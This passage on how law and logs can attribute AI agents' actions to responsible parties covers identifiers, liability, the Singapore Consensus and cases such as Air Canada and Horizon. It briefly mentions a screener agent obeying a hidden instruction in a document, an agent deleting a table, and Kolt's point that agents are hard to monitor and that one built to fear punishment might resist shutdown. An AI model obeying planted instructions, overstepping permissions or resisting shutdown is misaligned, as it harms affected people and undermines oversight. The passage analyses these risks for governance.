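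This unit corresponds to the agent type, or to one version of it. That is usually enough for a regulator, because the same code with the same settings and market data will normally place the same order, so examining the code can explain the trade. The ten screeners also run the same code, but each has read different documents and only one found the hidden instruction, so a similar rule for agents would also need to identify the copy.

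A related rule requires firms to be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. It accompanies a requirement that firms be able to cancel all their open orders in an emergency. Identifying both the software and the people responsible also suits AI agents, because an operator has to know which agent to stop and whom to ask for an explanation.

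The security rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and similar organisations to give every user of a system with electronic patient data a unique name or number. This prevents a ward's staff from sharing one login, which would cause the same problem as the service account shared by the ten data cleaners. The requirement has been workable because a hospital has a limited number of staff, and each person keeps the same name for years.

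A unique user name is useful only if someone reviews the log. Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital group in Florida, paid $5.5 million in 2017 to settle a case in which someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day for a year. The intruder reached the records of about 80,000 people. The login was assigned to one person, but nobody had disabled it or reviewed its activity.

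The rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access, so it does not clearly require a separate name for an agent that works through a nurse's login. In January 2025, the US health department proposed extending unique identifiers to technology assets, including software.

| Rule | Unit it names | What it leaves together |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | The system | Copies, sessions and sub-agents |
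| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Each use | Agents that take part in the same use |
| EU trade reports | The code or strategy behind a trade | Copies that run the same code |
| US health rule | The user | A user's sessions, and perhaps agents that use the same login |

Both older rules attach a record of each action to something lasting that an organisation can list in a register, and neither requires anyone to register every session. A rule for agents could work similarly. The company would register the type of agent and the person in charge of it, and its software would number the copies automatically. A regulator could then ask for a copy's number when it investigates, instead of collecting millions of them.

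### From an agent's name to a responsible party

Suppose the log proves that `archiver:07` deleted the orders table. Nobody can sue the archiver, because it has no legal standing and owns nothing with which to pay compensation. The law assigns duties to people and organisations. The AI Act, for example, defines every provider and deployer as a person, company, public authority or other body.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal rejected this. The customer had kept a screenshot of the conversation, so he did not have to rely on the airline's records to prove what the chatbot had said.

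A log that ends with an agent's name therefore has to connect to other records. For the orders table, several parties might have to answer for the loss, each for a different reason:

| Party | Why it might have to answer | Record that would help to show this |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, who started the task | She asked for the deletion or approved it | Her prompt and any approval |
| The company, as deployer | It let the archiver delete tables without a check | Changes to the agent's permissions, and who made them |
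| The developer of the agent software | The software misreads dates | The version number, and reports from other customers |
| The model provider | A new model version ignores instructions that the old one followed | The model version and the text of the call |
| The database host | It accepted a token that had already expired | The host's own log |

A record of the deletion would help with few of these questions, because the permission change may have happened months earlier in a system that does not log agents.

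A log that identifies both the agent and its user may not show whether the agent was allowed to act. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the user and has the user's permission. In March 2026, a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She considered it likely that the agent had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. With an identifier, Amazon would have known whose agent it was dealing with, but the companies would still have disagreed about whether the customer's permission was enough.

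### Kolt's argument

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks how far the law can treat AI agents like human ones. Employers, investors and clients have long relied on people who know more than they do and may have different interests. They usually manage this by rewarding good work, monitoring conduct, and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that each of these methods works less well for AI.

- **Rewards:** Bonuses and profit shares align a person's interests with the employer's. An AI agent does not necessarily care about money, and it often fails because it lacks the competence for a task, which a reward would not correct.
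- **Monitoring:** AI agents work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and some of their decisions are hard to judge even afterwards. Other AI systems can help to watch them, but may fail in the same ways.
- **Punishment:** Fines, prison and a bad reputation do not deter software. Building an agent that fears for its money or freedom could make it work against its owner or resist being shut down.

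Kolt concludes that the law has to act on the people and companies around the agent. This requires what he calls visibility, for which he points to the identifiers, live monitoring and logs that Chan and colleagues proposed. (He co-wrote the paper on identifiers for AI systems.) Monitoring on its own finds problems but neither prevents nor penalises them, so Kolt adds liability.

Responsibility is hard to assign because many parties contribute to an agent's behaviour, and each can blame the others or the agent. Ordinary agency law could make this worse. It tends to base a principal's liability for an agent's wrongdoing on how much control the principal has, so a company might reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. Kolt proposes asking who could have prevented the harm and who can repair it. The answer depends on who had information such as safety-test results, who could change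 the agent's design or operation, and who had the technical and financial resources.

He also borrows a rule from US agency law under which a principal is liable for negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. If the company let the archiver delete tables without first testing the archiver, the company would be liable under this rule for that decision, regardless of what the archiver did wrong that night. Kolt does not claim agency law applies directly to AI. He is also unsure about limiting liability to foreseeable harm, as agency law does, because AI agents often behave in ways nobody predicted.

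A weakness of his test is that asking who has the means to pay could lead to the richest company instead of the most careless one, and the model provider will often be richer than the deployer. A better first question is who could have prevented the harm, and it is the one that records can help to answer. But the records it requires, such as test reports, warnings and decisions about permissions, are missing from most agent logs.

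### The Singapore Consensus

An international group has tried to divide the practical work among the companies involved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. One, traceable identity, is that people should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation.

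Under this principle, an agent has a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent cannot pass on. The principle gives each party its own tasks:

| Party | Tasks for traceable identity |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Supply verifiable information about the model's origin and capabilities, and announce changes that require a new check |
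| Agent developer | Build the system that issues credentials, and let agents carry proof of who authorised them and for what |
| Deployer | Set identity rules for its own use of the agent, and renew or withdraw credentials when the agent or model changes |
| Cloud platform | Tie credentials to a trusted environment, so that a stolen one does not work elsewhere |

The Singapore Consensus also has a principle of auditability. Agent developers should record inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and let users inspect what an agent did for them. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering and use them to raise alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

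This is far more specific than Article 12 of the AI Act, but it is voluntary guidance, and Bengio and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory. It also assigns tasks without assigning liability. If a deployer fails to withdraw an old credential, the principle shows whose task it was, and a court might consider that, but the principle does not decide who pays for the damage. Some tasks remain shared. For instance, the organisations involved need a policy on whether an agent's credentials expire if it keeps running after the authorising user's session ends. If none of them writes one, each can say it expected another to do so.

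Bengio and colleagues report that Chinese guidance from 2026 calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, how it is deployed and what it can do. Singapore's framework for agents treats identity as a way to establish who is accountable for each agent. A public register would make it easier to trace an agent's name to a company, but only if the agent's owner had registered it.

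### Redress, or a convenient culprit

On one view, detailed attribution makes compensation possible. A job applicant who knows only that "the system" rejected her would struggle to show that anything went wrong. If a log shows that `screener:04` rejected her after reading someone else's hidden instruction, she has the start of a case. The company can also find the other applicants that copy rejected and reconsider them.

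EU law will make such records more valuable. A new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company with poor logs could therefore lose a case that it might have won with better ones. The directive covers only injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so neither the rejected applicant nor the owner of the orders table could use it for a purely financial or business loss. The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive with rules on evidence from high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

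The opposing view is that a precise log gives an organisation a convenient agent to blame. After the wrong payment in the earlier example, the company could tell its supplier that the checker had malfunctioned and had been disabled. This would sound like accountability even if the company had never tested whether the checker catches wrong account numbers. A new copy with the same instructions would make the same mistake. Kolt describes the general worry that companies will use an agent's autonomy to excuse themselves.

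A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Agent records would matter in these cases because defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to others.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failures can also fall on people who had little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The developer Lena approved 40 of her coding agent's actions in one day. If one of them had deleted important data, the log would show her approval, but it might not show that the request was vague or that she had only a few seconds to read it.

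Both views are partly right, and which one proves true depends largely on what the log records. If it records only what agents did, an investigation will always trace the failure to an agent. If the company also records who set the permissions, what the tests showed, which warnings staff dismissed and what a person saw when approving an action, the investigation can trace the failure to a manager or a design decision. Detailed records of agents are therefore worth keeping, as long as the records of supervision are equally detailed. Some failures will still have no single owner. Reid and colleagues include risks that no existing organisation is in a position to control, and better logs would not create an organisation that could control them.

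Courts have had little opportunity to test these rules, and no reported judgment yet seems to have depended on a log that separated one agent from another. The disputes so far have concerned chat records, as in the case against OpenAI, or whether an agent identified itself.

### Innocent account holders and the people who hold the logs

A wrong attribution does the most damage when someone acts on it automatically. A stolen key or a false match in a search of a provider's sessions can point to a customer who did nothing wrong. If the provider suspends that customer's account, all the customer's agents may stop at once, including those that take orders or answer patients' questions.

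How sure should the provider be? Let p be the probability that the account is the right one, B the harm that a correct suspension prevents, and C the harm that a wrong one causes. Suspension does more good than harm if

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a correct suspension prevents €2,000 of fraud, while a wrong one costs an innocent business €18,000 in lost orders. The provider should then suspend only if it is more than 90% sure the suspension is correct. But if it counts only its own loss from a wrong suspension, €200 in fees, the threshold falls to about 9%. A provider that does not have to compensate innocent customers will therefore tend to suspend too readily. A narrower measure, such as pausing one session, or a quick appeal reduces the loss from a mistake and so justifies acting on weaker evidence.

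The worst known case of this kind involved accounting software, not AI. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many on the basis of records from Horizon, the Post Office's computer system, that showed money missing from their branches. In 2019, a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, its supplier, could change a branch's accounts without the person who ran it knowing. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

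The accused could not easily defend themselves because Fujitsu held the detailed logs and the Post Office decided which ones to request. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it was not, which is hard to do without access to its records. A company that uses an agent log to accuse an employee or a customer has a similar advantage. It chose what to record, it can search every entry, and it decides which ones to show.

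The AI Act's logging rules do little to correct this. Regulators can obtain the logs, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not give the rejected job applicant a right to see them. Another article allows her to ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision, and the GDPR allows her to ask for her own personal data, but neither necessarily includes the agent's steps. The user-facing records in the Singapore Consensus would help more in a case like Lena's or Alice's, because users could check what an agent had done in their name before anyone accused them of it.
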